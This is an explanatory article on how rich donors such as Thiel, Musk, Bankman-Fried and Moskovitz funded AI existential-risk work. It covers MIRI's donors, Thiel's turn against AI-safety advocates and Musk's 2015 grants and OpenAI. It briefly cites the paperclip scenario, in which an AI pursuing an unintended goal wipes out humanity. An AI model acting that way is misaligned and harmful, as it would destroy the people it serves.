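# Billionaire donors and the AI risk debate: Thiel, Musk, Bankman-Fried and the influence of private wealth

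## Who are the rich donors behind work on AI catastrophe?

Since the mid-2000s, a small group of very rich people, most of them from the technology and cryptocurrency industries, has paid for much of the work on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The best known are Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal; Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Their money went to research institutes, conferences and campaigns. Some also went into companies that build AI, which is one reason people still argue about what these donors wanted and what they got.

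### The ideas they paid for

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that on many theories of value, even a fairly small reduction in such a risk has enormous expected value, meaning the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it. With about eight billion people alive today, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. The figure is vastly larger if it includes everyone who might be born later. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it.

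AI joined nuclear war and engineered pandemics on the list of existential risks because of the worry that a system much more capable than people might pursue a goal its makers never quite intended, and that humans might be in the way. In the stock example, which the Anchorage Daily News retold in a July 2023 report on student AI clubs, a system with the mundane goal of making paper clips wipes out humanity in the process. AI safety is the research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, here mainly catastrophic harm.

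Much of the money came through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. Early on, EA urged graduates of elite universities to take well-paid jobs and give the money to causes such as mosquito nets for malarial countries. Over time, according to the same newspaper report, the movement gave global poverty lower priority and AI higher priority. EA reasoning encourages this shift. The Centre for Effective Altruism explains in *Effective altruism in depth* that, all else equal, work on a neglected problem does more good than work on a crowded one, and gives AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) as an example.

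In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed staff of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that changed its name in 2013 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In his notes, Karnofsky (2011) accepted that hostile AI was an existential risk, but he refused to back the institute on the argument that an infinitesimal chance of success is enough when the payoff is astronomical. He wanted a credible team and a workable plan first. The staff said they agreed with that standard, but they and Karnofsky still disagreed about whether the institute met it.

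### Why the field leaned on private donors

Work on preventing extinction has almost no customers. The people with the most at stake are not born yet and cannot pay, and those who are alive benefit whether they pay or not. Governments face a similar problem. Reducing disaster risk is a global public good, as the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) at Oxford pointed out, so each nation tends to underinvest in it because it would pay the full cost of its effort but receive only a small share of the benefit. A minister's speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) adds that the harm from neglect falls on later generations, who have no part in today's budgets.

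For years, AI safety got few of the university posts and science grants that support much other research without customers. When Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker (an organisation that decides which projects receive a donor's money), evaluated MIRI in 2016, it expected the institute to get less money from traditional funders than most other research Open Philanthropy could support. It also found few people who were clearly qualified to judge MIRI's papers. Its spokesman Mike Levine later told the Anchorage Daily News that the risks from AI had received too little attention partly because people saw them as speculative.

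A rich individual can fund an idea he believes in without having to persuade a review panel or voters. This freedom is the best argument for private donors in a new field, but it protects bad ideas as well as good ones. Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who helped teach a class on human extinction, found that the donor-backed community posted its work on its own online forums and revised it in response to comments there. He liked the readable writing but thought the arrangement bypassed academia and the precision of expert vetting.

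### The people

Thiel invested in Facebook, LinkedIn and other technology companies, and Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* lists the Singularity Institute among the causes he backed. His support began in December 2005, when he offered to match up to $100,000 in donations, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He later stopped giving and turned against the cause.

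Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, helped found OpenAI the same year, and started a rival company, xAI, in 2023. He is far richer than the other donors discussed here. SpaceX's stock-market listing in June 2026 made him the first trillionaire, CBS News reported in *Elon Musk becomes the world's first trillionaire with SpaceX's IPO*. He had lost more than $600 billion of that by late July but was back at $1.04 trillion in October, according to the Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again as SpaceX claws back post-IPO slump*. The article also described SpaceX as an AI and social media company.

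Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's largest donors until FTX collapsed in November 2022. Customers lost more than $8 billion. His deputies testified that he had directed them to take customer deposits to cover shortfalls at Alameda Research, his hedge fund, as Protos recounts in *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*. He is serving a 25-year sentence, and he lost his appeal and applied for a presidential pardon in the same week of June 2026, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

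Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, co-founded two institutes that study existential risk. Vitalik Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

### Four ways the money acts

Grants, which bring the donor no financial return, largely determine who can afford to be in the field. The Anchorage Daily News reported that by mid-2023 Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on increasing the supply of people to work on AI risk. That included more than $1.5 million to launch a Stanford programme on existential risk, and a fellowship that could pay undergraduate organisers up to $80,000 a year.

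An investment buys part of a company, along with a claim on its profits and sometimes a say in how it is run. The most important companies here are frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which build the most capable general models. The same friendships can lead to both donations and investments. The journalist Keach Hagey, in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (2025), describes how Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, influenced Thiel's early AI investments and helped connect Thiel with DeepMind.

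Political spending covers lobbying, campaigns for or against a bill, and super PACs, which are US committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. A recipient can put a grant toward political work after the donor has given it. In 2021 Buterin donated some of the cryptocurrency SHIB to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In March 2026, five years after the gift, he distanced himself from some of the institute's newer policy work, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026).

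Finally, a rich donor can influence where other people's money goes by speaking publicly, which costs nothing. When Karnofsky complained in 2011 that few impressive people endorsed the Singularity Institute, its staff named Thiel and Tallinn. Karnofsky had not known about Tallinn, and said that a conversation with Tallinn might push him toward changing his mind. The two men corresponded that May and June. Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy, which began funding the institute in 2016. That endorsement alone does not explain the later grants, since Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute in 2012 and Open Philanthropy credits years of informal talks with the institute for part of its interest in AI. But having a famous backer got the institute a second look from Karnofsky, who would soon control far more money than Thiel ever gave it.

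### One institute's donors

MIRI is a useful case because it is old, has always depended on donations, and publishes a list of donors. These four entries come from that list, *Top Contributors*, which MIRI last updated on 30 April 2026.

| Donor | Whose money | Total to MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $15,925,143 |
| Vitalik Buterin | His own | $5,411,216 |
| Thiel Foundation | Thiel | $1,627,000 |
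| Alameda Research | Bankman-Fried's hedge fund | $132,226 |

Thiel gave only about a tenth as much as Open Philanthropy in total, but he gave when the institute depended on a few big donors. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's study of the institute's tax filings, reports that he and two other people gave $323,000 in 2007, $125,000 of it from Thiel. The outsider had expected to find a broad base of small donations, but found that a few big donors supplied most of the revenue. The dependence was clearer three years later, when staff told Karnofsky that they had brought in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel, and that they spent about $500,000 a year. These are rough figures from a conversation, but they imply that without Thiel's money, income would have been between $250,000 and $450,000, too little to cover spending unless someone else had stepped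 in.

Thiel stopped being a major donor soon after. MIRI's November 2021 donor list already included the Thiel Foundation among past contributors, which then meant it had given less than $500 since the start of 2015.

Donors with cryptocurrency fortunes and professional grantmakers replaced him. In January 2014 Jed McCaleb, the creator of the Ripple payment system, gave MIRI $500,000 in Ripple's currency, XRP, as CoinDesk reported in *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* (2014). Open Philanthropy's first grant, in 2016, was also $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it because of strong reservations about the research. Its view later softened, and MIRI (2020) announced a two-year grant of $7,703,750 from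 Open Philanthropy.

In May 2021, MIRI announced in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) that it had received $4,378,159 from Buterin and $15,592,829 from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. The donor list covers only people who gave $5,000 or more and wish to be recognised, so it can leave out even a donor this large. The same investor had given $1.01 million a few years earlier, so the two gifts come to about $16.6 million, more than Open Philanthropy's total. MIRI's financial page, *Transparency and Financials*, lists the investor first among its largest donors and Thiel's foundation sixth.

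The list has other gaps. MIRI counts matching funds in a donor's total, so some of that money may have come from someone else. Money that passes through an intermediary is listed under the intermediary's name. Musk, for instance, does not appear, but the Future of Life Institute does, at $412,252, and MIRI had received some of the largest awards from the grants programme that his $10 million financed. *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser* (2015) traces that programme to a conference in Puerto Rico. Alameda's small figure is a poor measure of Bankman-Fried's importance as a donor, because his big gifts went elsewhere.

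MIRI's most recent fundraising shows how lopsided the giving remains. Its December 2025 drive aimed for $6 million and raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors, plus $1.6 million in matching money. In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI then reported $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Moskovitz, who gave more than five times as much as the 350 donors combined. MIRI also suspected that a slump in cryptocurrency prices had reduced the December total.

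### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2005 | Thiel begins matching donations to the Singularity Institute. |
| May 2006 | The institute holds its first Singularity Summit, a public conference on AI and the future, at Stanford; *SIAI—An Examination* names Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as partners in founding it. |
| December 2010 | Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, start matching gifts to the institute up to $125,000, by the dates in Timelines Wiki. |
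| January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute brings AI researchers together in Puerto Rico, and Musk gives $10 million for safety research. |
| December 2015 | Musk and others launch OpenAI as a nonprofit. |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a priority and gives MIRI its first grant. |
| May 2021 | MIRI announces almost $20 million from Buterin and an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. |
| November 2022 | FTX collapses. |
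| November 2023 | A Manhattan jury convicts Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, as Protos reports. |
| Late 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving. |
| June 2026 | MIRI announces Moskovitz's $10 million, Musk becomes the first trillionaire, and an appeals court upholds Bankman-Fried's conviction. |

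## Why did Peter Thiel turn against the people he funded?

Thiel's best-documented support for people who worried about AI is the $1.6 million that MIRI credits to the Thiel Foundation, but he also helped in other ways. On 13 February 2006, while his first matching offer was still open, he joined the institute's Board of Advisors, according to Timelines Wiki. The first Singularity Summit followed three months later. Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), in a passage reprinted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*, describes how the summit grew over six years into a prominent forum for futurists, AI researchers, science fiction authors and transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities. The institute sold the summit to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley education business, in December 2012.

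Thiel also backed people around the institute. When Michael Vassar stepped down as its president in 2012 to start MetaMed with Tallinn, Thiel invested $500,000 in the company. MetaMed sold wealthy clients custom reviews of the medical research relevant to their cases. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, an August 2024 post from the rationalist community (people who gathered around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well), adds that Thiel funded Leverage Research for many years and spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013. Leverage was a Bay Area group that studied psychology and social change.

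Thiel's foundation presented its AI giving as support for technology. A description of the foundation in New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) lists its aims as technological progress and long-term thinking, and includes AI research alongside life extension and seasteading (founding new communities at sea).

### His account of the break

Thiel has told the story at least twice, first on 4 November 2022 at a Stanford conference on academic freedom, in a talk that Stanford (2022) lists as "The End of the Future", and again in January 2023 at the Oxford Union, a student debating society. New Savanna has a transcript of the Oxford passage. Thiel said that around 2003 people thought a machine as smart as a human would be "kind of dangerous", but they planned to work hard at making it friendly, and the mood was utopian. In his account,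 the institute wanted faster progress with a little care. By 2015, when he had reconnected with many of these people, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast, and the project had sunk into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp", a reference to the Nevada desert festival. At Stanford he said they had gone from transhumanist to Luddite in 15 years.

Thiel said that an April 2022 post by Yudkowsky confirmed his suspicion. The post announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy, arguing that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard to, and that the remaining task was to help it die with slightly more dignity. The post can't explain Thiel's change of heart in 2015, since it was written seven years later, but he was right that it was far from the utopian mood he remembered.

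The rest of his story is easy to check, because Timelines Wiki collects the institute's official mission statements.

| Period | The institute's stated mission |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI |
| From May 2007 | Develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying" general AI |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, foster a research community, and improve humanity's chance of surviving future technology |
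| From 2013 | Do research, raise awareness and give advice; build such an AI only "as necessary" |

Thiel is right that the institute originally meant to build advanced AI. In 2001 it started developing a programming language for that purpose, but cancelled the project in 2003. In 2007 it made the AI developer Ben Goertzel its director of research, and the next year it backed OpenCog, his attempt to build a general AI.

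But the institute was concerned about safety before Thiel became involved. Yudkowsky concluded sometime between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the institute published his *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. An early profile of Thiel in Reason, which describes the second summit in September 2007, gave the institute's "chief goal" as ensuring that smarter-than-human machines would be friendly to humans. By about 2010, when Thiel gave $250,000 in a single year, the mission statement mentioned human survival.

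"Luddite" is also a poor description of MIRI in 2015. That year it ran workshops on logic and decision theory and helped organise the Puerto Rico conference. It had already retreated from building AI two years earlier, and Yudkowsky's public campaign to halt advanced AI development did not start until 2023. Thiel seems to have read that later position back into 2015. A more modest version of his story holds up better: he heard a promise to build friendly AI and cared mostly about getting it built, while Yudkowsky cared more and more about making it friendly, and after some years it became obvious that they wanted different things.

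The records don't show that this disagreement ended the funding. MIRI's November 2021 donor list indicates that the Thiel Foundation had given less than $500 since the start of 2015, so its sizeable gifts had ended by about the time he says he noticed the change, and possibly well before. The sale of the summit may have mattered as much as the disagreement. Thiel had been one of the institute's largest early donors and one of its advisers, and his money kept it open, but this didn't give him control over its views, which moved away from what he wanted.

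### The case against slowing AI down

Thiel's mature argument starts from politics. He follows René Girard, the French thinker who held that people want things largely because other people want them, which makes rivalry unavoidable. Rivals can all get richer in a growing economy, but without growth one person's gain is another's loss, and Thiel expects such a society to turn nasty and then authoritarian. He therefore sees stagnation as a danger in itself, one that supporters of a policy that prevents accidents by preventing growth tend to leave out.

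He also thinks stagnation has mostly arrived. One of his examples is travel, where top speeds rose for centuries, from sailing ships to railways to jets, then fell when the supersonic airliner Concorde retired in 2003. He sees computing as the exception, and within computing he now looks to AI for progress. He told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025 that without AI "there's just nothing going on". But his expectations for AI are fairly modest. He compared it to the internet of the late 1990s and was unsure it would be enough to end the stagnation.

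The next step in the argument is that a danger that crosses borders seems to need an authority that does too, and the more people fear the danger, the more power they will give that authority. In Thiel's religious version, the Antichrist, the false saviour who in Christian tradition appears before the end of the world, would come to power "by talking about Armageddon all the time". IBTimes UK's *Top JD Vance Donor's Claims That Pope Leo Is 'Antichrist'* quotes this line from the Douthat interview. Thiel argues that worldwide control can arrive without a treaty. He said that most countries follow the US Food and Drug Administration's lead on medicines, and that nobody could build a new type of nuclear reactor in Argentina, because people would trust American regulators over Argentinian ones.

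Thiel's favourite piece of evidence is Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about what would happen if some future invention made it easy to destroy civilisation. At Stanford, Thiel read out four measures from it: restrict technological development, make sure the population does not contain the usual wide range of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, and establish effective global governance. He used the paper again at Oxford, and a listener complained in *Peter Thiel’s speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation* that he had grossly misquoted it. Thiel presented the four measures as a programme, whereas Bostrom discusses them as possible ways to stabilise such a world and weighs their drawbacks. The list is still alarming, and a reader can wonder who would be in charge without thinking that Bostrom wants a police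 state.

The last step in the argument is that such a state would be worse than the dangers it was meant to prevent, and would last longer. People can flee a bad national government, and foreign rivals can outcompete or defeat it, but a world government would have no rivals and its people would have nowhere to flee. The people in charge could also keep the surveillance after losing interest in safety. *A remarkable word of warning*, a sympathetic account of the Oxford speech in the Christian magazine WORLD, describes the speech as a full-throated defence of classical liberalism.

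Thiel's position is closer to that of the people he attacks than it sounds. A permanent world tyranny would count as an existential risk, since the term covers more than extinction. Both sides should therefore ask whether a proposed control on AI reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than it raises the chance of a permanent tyranny, after accounting for lost growth. Thiel's answer depends on such controls greatly raising the chance of tyranny and only slightly reducing the chance of catastrophe. He has argued at length about tyranny but said very little about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

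Thiel's own statements about AI risk lend support to the people he turned against. At Stanford he granted that nobody would ever know whether a superhuman AI was aligned, and called this a very deep problem that people had avoided for 20 years. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* records that in August 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the frightening story about AI was "way more compelling" and that effective altruists were, this time, "winning the arguments". The post also credits him with making the strongest case he could against racing China to build AI. He remained opposed to the effective altruists, though. He has long predicted that governments will regulate or outlaw AI as they did other technologies, and in his view opponents are more worrying when they are winning the arguments.

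Thiel's estimate of AI's importance creates a further difficulty for his argument. If AI is only about as big as the early internet, slowing it would reduce growth by less than his argument requires. But if it is powerful enough to rescue a stagnant civilisation, it is harder to be relaxed about what else it might do.

### From San Francisco to Nashville

In September 2025 Thiel took the argument to the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco, where his host was ACTS 17 Collective, a nonprofit that promotes Christianity in the technology industry. Smith (2025) called the lectures an unusual intellectual journey in *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club*. Tickets for the four lectures cost $200. The organisers asked the audience to keep the contents off the record, but someone recorded them.

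According to The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025), Thiel called critics of technology or AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist". He said on the first night that the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in an earlier age, but in this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like "Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute his funding had helped to sustain. Reason (2025), which also obtained the recordings, was more sympathetic and found the lectures surprisingly libertarian. It pointed out that Thiel never says who the Antichrist is and instead describes a system that he fears will arise this century. The two accounts are compatible, since Thiel uses living people to illustrate a theory about systems.

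Thiel contrasts the Antichrist with the *katechon*, a Greek word from St Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians for whatever holds the final evil back. The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* quotes him conceding that anything strong enough to do this is also strong enough to become the Antichrist. He called the United States the natural candidate for both roles.

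Thiel is also suspicious of philanthropists. He has said that the Antichrist would probably present as a great humanitarian, a very great philanthropist and an effective altruist. In the lectures he called Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and one of the world's largest donors, a "Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde-type", according to Relevant's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist*. This is an odd position for a man with his own foundation, but it follows from the argument, since people who spend billions on saving everybody deserve suspicion if such promises lead to tyranny.

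In 2026 Thiel went to Paris and then, in March, to Rome, where he lectured a few streets from the Vatican. *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) reports that Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous". The Catholic universities first linked to the event later denied any official part in it, according to the National Catholic Reporter.

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV joined the argument with his first encyclical, a formal teaching letter, in which he declared that AI "must be disarmed" and asked for more international regulation. Thiel answered on 30 June at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado, where he debated the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. Walters (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel in Aspen* that Thiel argued some Americans might listen to the pope but people in China would not, so the encyclical would slow only the American side of the race. He said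 Leo was in effect "working for the Chinese Communists", and the audience laughed. Fukuyama thought the greater danger was abandoning the institutions that have sustained democracy, and Thiel replied that those institutions had become a cause of paralysis.

Thiel's Aspen argument does not depend on his claims about the Antichrist, and it is hard to reconcile with his San Francisco one. In San Francisco he objected that AI regulation would spread over the whole world, while in Aspen he objected that China would ignore it. He could combine the two by arguing that rules that bind everyone require a tyranny, while rules that bind only the West let a rival win. But that leaves out agreements between independent governments, such as the treaties that limit nuclear and chemical weapons.

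On 13 July Thiel published "The Pope and the Antichrist" in First Things, a conservative religious journal. Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) reproduces a passage in which he says the Antichrist interests him chiefly because nobody else talks about the subject. According to Relevant, the essay raises the possibility that the late Pope Francis was the Antichrist. The headline of Lichtenberg's *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026) described Thiel's Antichrist as "a tech and climate regulator".

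By the autumn Thiel was questioning motives. He gave another lecture series in Nashville, and Politico obtained recordings of the 28 September and 5 October talks. In *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, Tuddenham (2026) reports that Thiel said Barack Obama and the pope had noticed AI's unpopularity and wanted to profit from it, and that the pope needed a distraction from the church's child abuse scandals. Thiel also said that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI".

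The charge against the pope does not fit the dates. Letters from Leo's *In Fourth Attack, Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV of Using AI*, which openly supports the pope, notes that Leo named AI as a priority on 10 May 2025, two days after his election, and has met abuse survivors repeatedly since. On the last night, 19 October, Thiel told the Nashville audience not to leave finance, technology and politics to people in other cities, according to a recording described in Letters from Leo's *The Global Capital of Protestantism*. He said they would lose if they gave up on "the battle of ideas".

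### What his critics answer

Yudkowsky's case rests on a technical claim that Thiel has mostly not addressed. In an Atlantic article quoted by Gizmodo, Yudkowsky wrote that current technology does not give anyone "enough control over how a smart AI would turn out". He proposes an international treaty that would stop the race to superintelligence by binding all the companies at once. That is drastic, but it is far from stopping all science, and a treaty between governments is not a world government. Thiel's best reply would be that enforcing a lasting ban would need inspectors in data centres everywhere, and perhaps more intrusion as computers improve. It is fair to ask how far that intrusion would go, but this does not answer the claim about control. The listener who objected to Thiel's use of Bostrom's paper also complained that the Oxford speech had no object-level argument about AI.

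*There's no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (2023), an existential risk researcher's reply to the same speech, argues that markets will supply too little prevention of a global catastrophe, so somebody has to make rules. Thiel can accept this and still fear the people who make them, but he has not explained what, other than more growth, should prevent a catastrophe instead.

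Theologians have criticised Thiel more harshly than the AI researchers have. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who advises the Vatican on technology, wrote an essay that treats Thiel's thinking as an American heresy, and Patheos' *Peter Thiel’s Political & Theological Vision* (2026) discusses the charge. David Gibson, who directs Fordham University's Center on Religion and Culture, analysed the recordings for The Verge. According to Relevant's summary of his analysis, Thiel offers "a fairly standard-issue American evangelical worldview" once the Greek and the footnotes are removed. Gibson also disputed the claim that nobody else talks about the end times, since they have fascinated Americans from the religious revivals of the colonial era to the best-selling *Left Behind* novels.

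Some of the religious objections also weaken Thiel's argument about AI. Thiel relies on a verse in St Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, in which sudden destruction comes while people are saying "peace and safety". He takes the phrase as the Antichrist's slogan, and so as a warning about safety campaigners. The usual reading is that the verse describes complacent people who believe all is well. On that reading, it supports Yudkowsky's warnings about AI better than it supports Thiel's argument.

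Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, shares Thiel's fear of a global system of control, but its article *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse* questions why an Antichrist would halt technology at all, since a tyrant who got his power from machines would presumably want better ones. Thiel answers that new inventions might threaten a ruler's position, which is plausible for some inventions but much less so for surveillance. *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*, published by Genealogies of Modernity, argues that Thiel has reversed the ideas of his own teacher, Girard, who used the Bible to expose the violence behind political order, whereas the katechon makes such violence holy.

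The most common objection is about Thiel's financial interests. Tuddenham writes that critics have noticed how closely Thiel's Antichrist resembles the people who want to regulate his businesses. Gizmodo made the same complaint in 2025. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, and was an early investor in DeepMind.

Thiel's investments are a good reason to check his claims carefully, especially those that rest on his judgement about which dangers are exaggerated, but they cannot show that the claims are false. Financial interests don't even reliably predict what a rich man will say about regulation. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk publicly backed him. All three have more at stake in AI than Thiel does. A cynic can find a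 selfish motive for them too, since a slower race may suit whoever is ahead, and this is part of the problem with arguing from motives. Dismissing Thiel's claims because of his investments is also the same kind of argument that he made in Nashville against Obama and the pope.

The UnPopulist makes a better version of this argument, which holds even if Thiel is sincere. A world tyranny would need to watch its population, and companies like Palantir build tools that governments can use for surveillance. Thiel accepts at least part of this. When Peter Robinson, who has interviewed him for the Hoover Institution, asked about AI and Chinese totalitarianism, Thiel called the talk around AI somewhat exaggerated but agreed that computers would bring "more powerful Leninist controls", including face recognition that tracks people everywhere. On his own premises, faster AI progress could strengthen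 the kind of state he fears, so his case against regulation has to account for that risk.

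## How did Elon Musk go from paying for AI safety research to running an AI company?

Musk made his $10 million gift soon after the Future of Life Institute's Puerto Rico conference in January 2015. Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the institute in 2014. In January 2015 it also published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, along with the founders of DeepMind. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes Musk explaining that leading AI researchers were saying safety mattered and that he agreed with them.

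The institute, then run entirely by volunteers, invited proposals for the first $6 million of Musk's gift. Nearly 300 applicants responded, and on 1 July it announced 37 winning projects that would share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy, then a project of GiveWell, added $1,186,000 because its staff thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The institute kept the remaining $4 million for whichever areas looked most promising later.

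Three of the winning teams were studying how an AI system could learn what people want by watching what they do. Others worked on systems that explain their decisions, on human control of AI weapons, and on the economic effects of AI. MIRI won a grant for work on keeping a superintelligent system's interests in line with human values, and Oxford and Cambridge got a joint policy centre.

According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Musk required the institute to pay out $2 million of his donation in each of three years, so any project shorter than that would have left part of the budget unused. Open Philanthropy's contribution avoided this problem, and its staff persuaded many applicants to extend their projects.

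Open Philanthropy also supplied a member of the review panel that helped decide how to spend Musk's first AI safety money. He was Dario Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers and now the head of Anthropic, one of Musk's main competitors. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Amodei argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten went through and four won grants, and Open Philanthropy's impression was that they would have failed without him.

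### What the grants achieved

The 2017 update is the best public evaluation of the programme. It covers the first year and a half of research and tries to estimate counterfactual impact, meaning how a gift changed what would otherwise have happened. These are its main judgements.

| Grants | Open Philanthropy's view |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the programme |
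| 8 | Went to people or organisations in effective altruism who were somewhat likely to do similar work anyway |
| 6 | Policy and strategy projects that it probably would not have funded; some might have happened anyway |
| 2 | Went to a rationality training centre and its summer school, and were likely to be valuable |

The groups do not add up to 37, and some may overlap. Still, on these figures only about a third of the grants looked both useful and dependent on the programme. Open Philanthropy had low confidence even in that because it had not studied the projects in depth.

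The institute reported that the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. Many researchers therefore encountered the subject, but these counts are weak evidence of progress, since the workshop total includes events that grantees only took part in. Open Philanthropy used the counts only as a rough guide to exposure to the subject.

It had also become "somewhat more concerned" about researchers who presented work they would have done anyway as AI safety. This problem is predictable when a donor creates a new fund. Many academics can describe a project on reliable software or uncertain predictions in terms of safety without changing it, and a panel has trouble telling them apart from people who have changed direction. The small size of the grants made this worse, because few laboratories would reorganise their research for so little money. Many grants ran for three years at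 an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost.

The institute also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and GiveWell thought this might have been one reason some good teams at leading universities withdrew. GiveWell noticed that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. That area turned out to matter most, and every frontier AI company now builds its models this way.

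The indirect effects may have been larger. Open Philanthropy credited the programme with making safety research look more legitimate to academics in neighbouring fields. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who led one of the funded projects, got similar language into a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation. But an official there had contacted him partly because of the open letter, which had cost far less than $10 million, and Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grants had played any part.

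Open Philanthropy was not a neutral evaluator, since it had helped pay for the programme. Daniel Dewey, whose opinions make up much of the update, had helped run the programme before Open Philanthropy hired him, and Institute staff read the page before publication. A friendly evaluator has little reason to invent faults, so the criticisms deserve more weight than the praise. Allowing for that bias, the programme still had decent results for a first attempt. It produced a handful of good projects and many introductions, though some of the money made very little difference.

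### A nonprofit to beat Google

While the panel was still choosing among the proposals, Musk was discussing a different response to the danger. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to him that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so he thought someone other than Google should develop it first. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released through the court case and OpenAI's posts.

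In June Altman suggested that five people should govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever the answer wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The board never came about, but both men seemed to find it natural that a few rich technologists should have the job.

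Musk's fear centred on DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. He wrote in February 2016 that its progress was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Fortune (2023) traces the end of his friendship with Google co-founder Larry Page to the fight over hiring Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist.

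OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit. In a draft opening for the announcement, Musk promised that it would develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free of any duty to make a profit, and wrote that the power of AI should not be "overly concentrated". His colleagues had planned on a figure of $100 million, but Musk had argued that this would sound hopeless next to Google's spending. He wrote that they should announce a $1 billion commitment, adding, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

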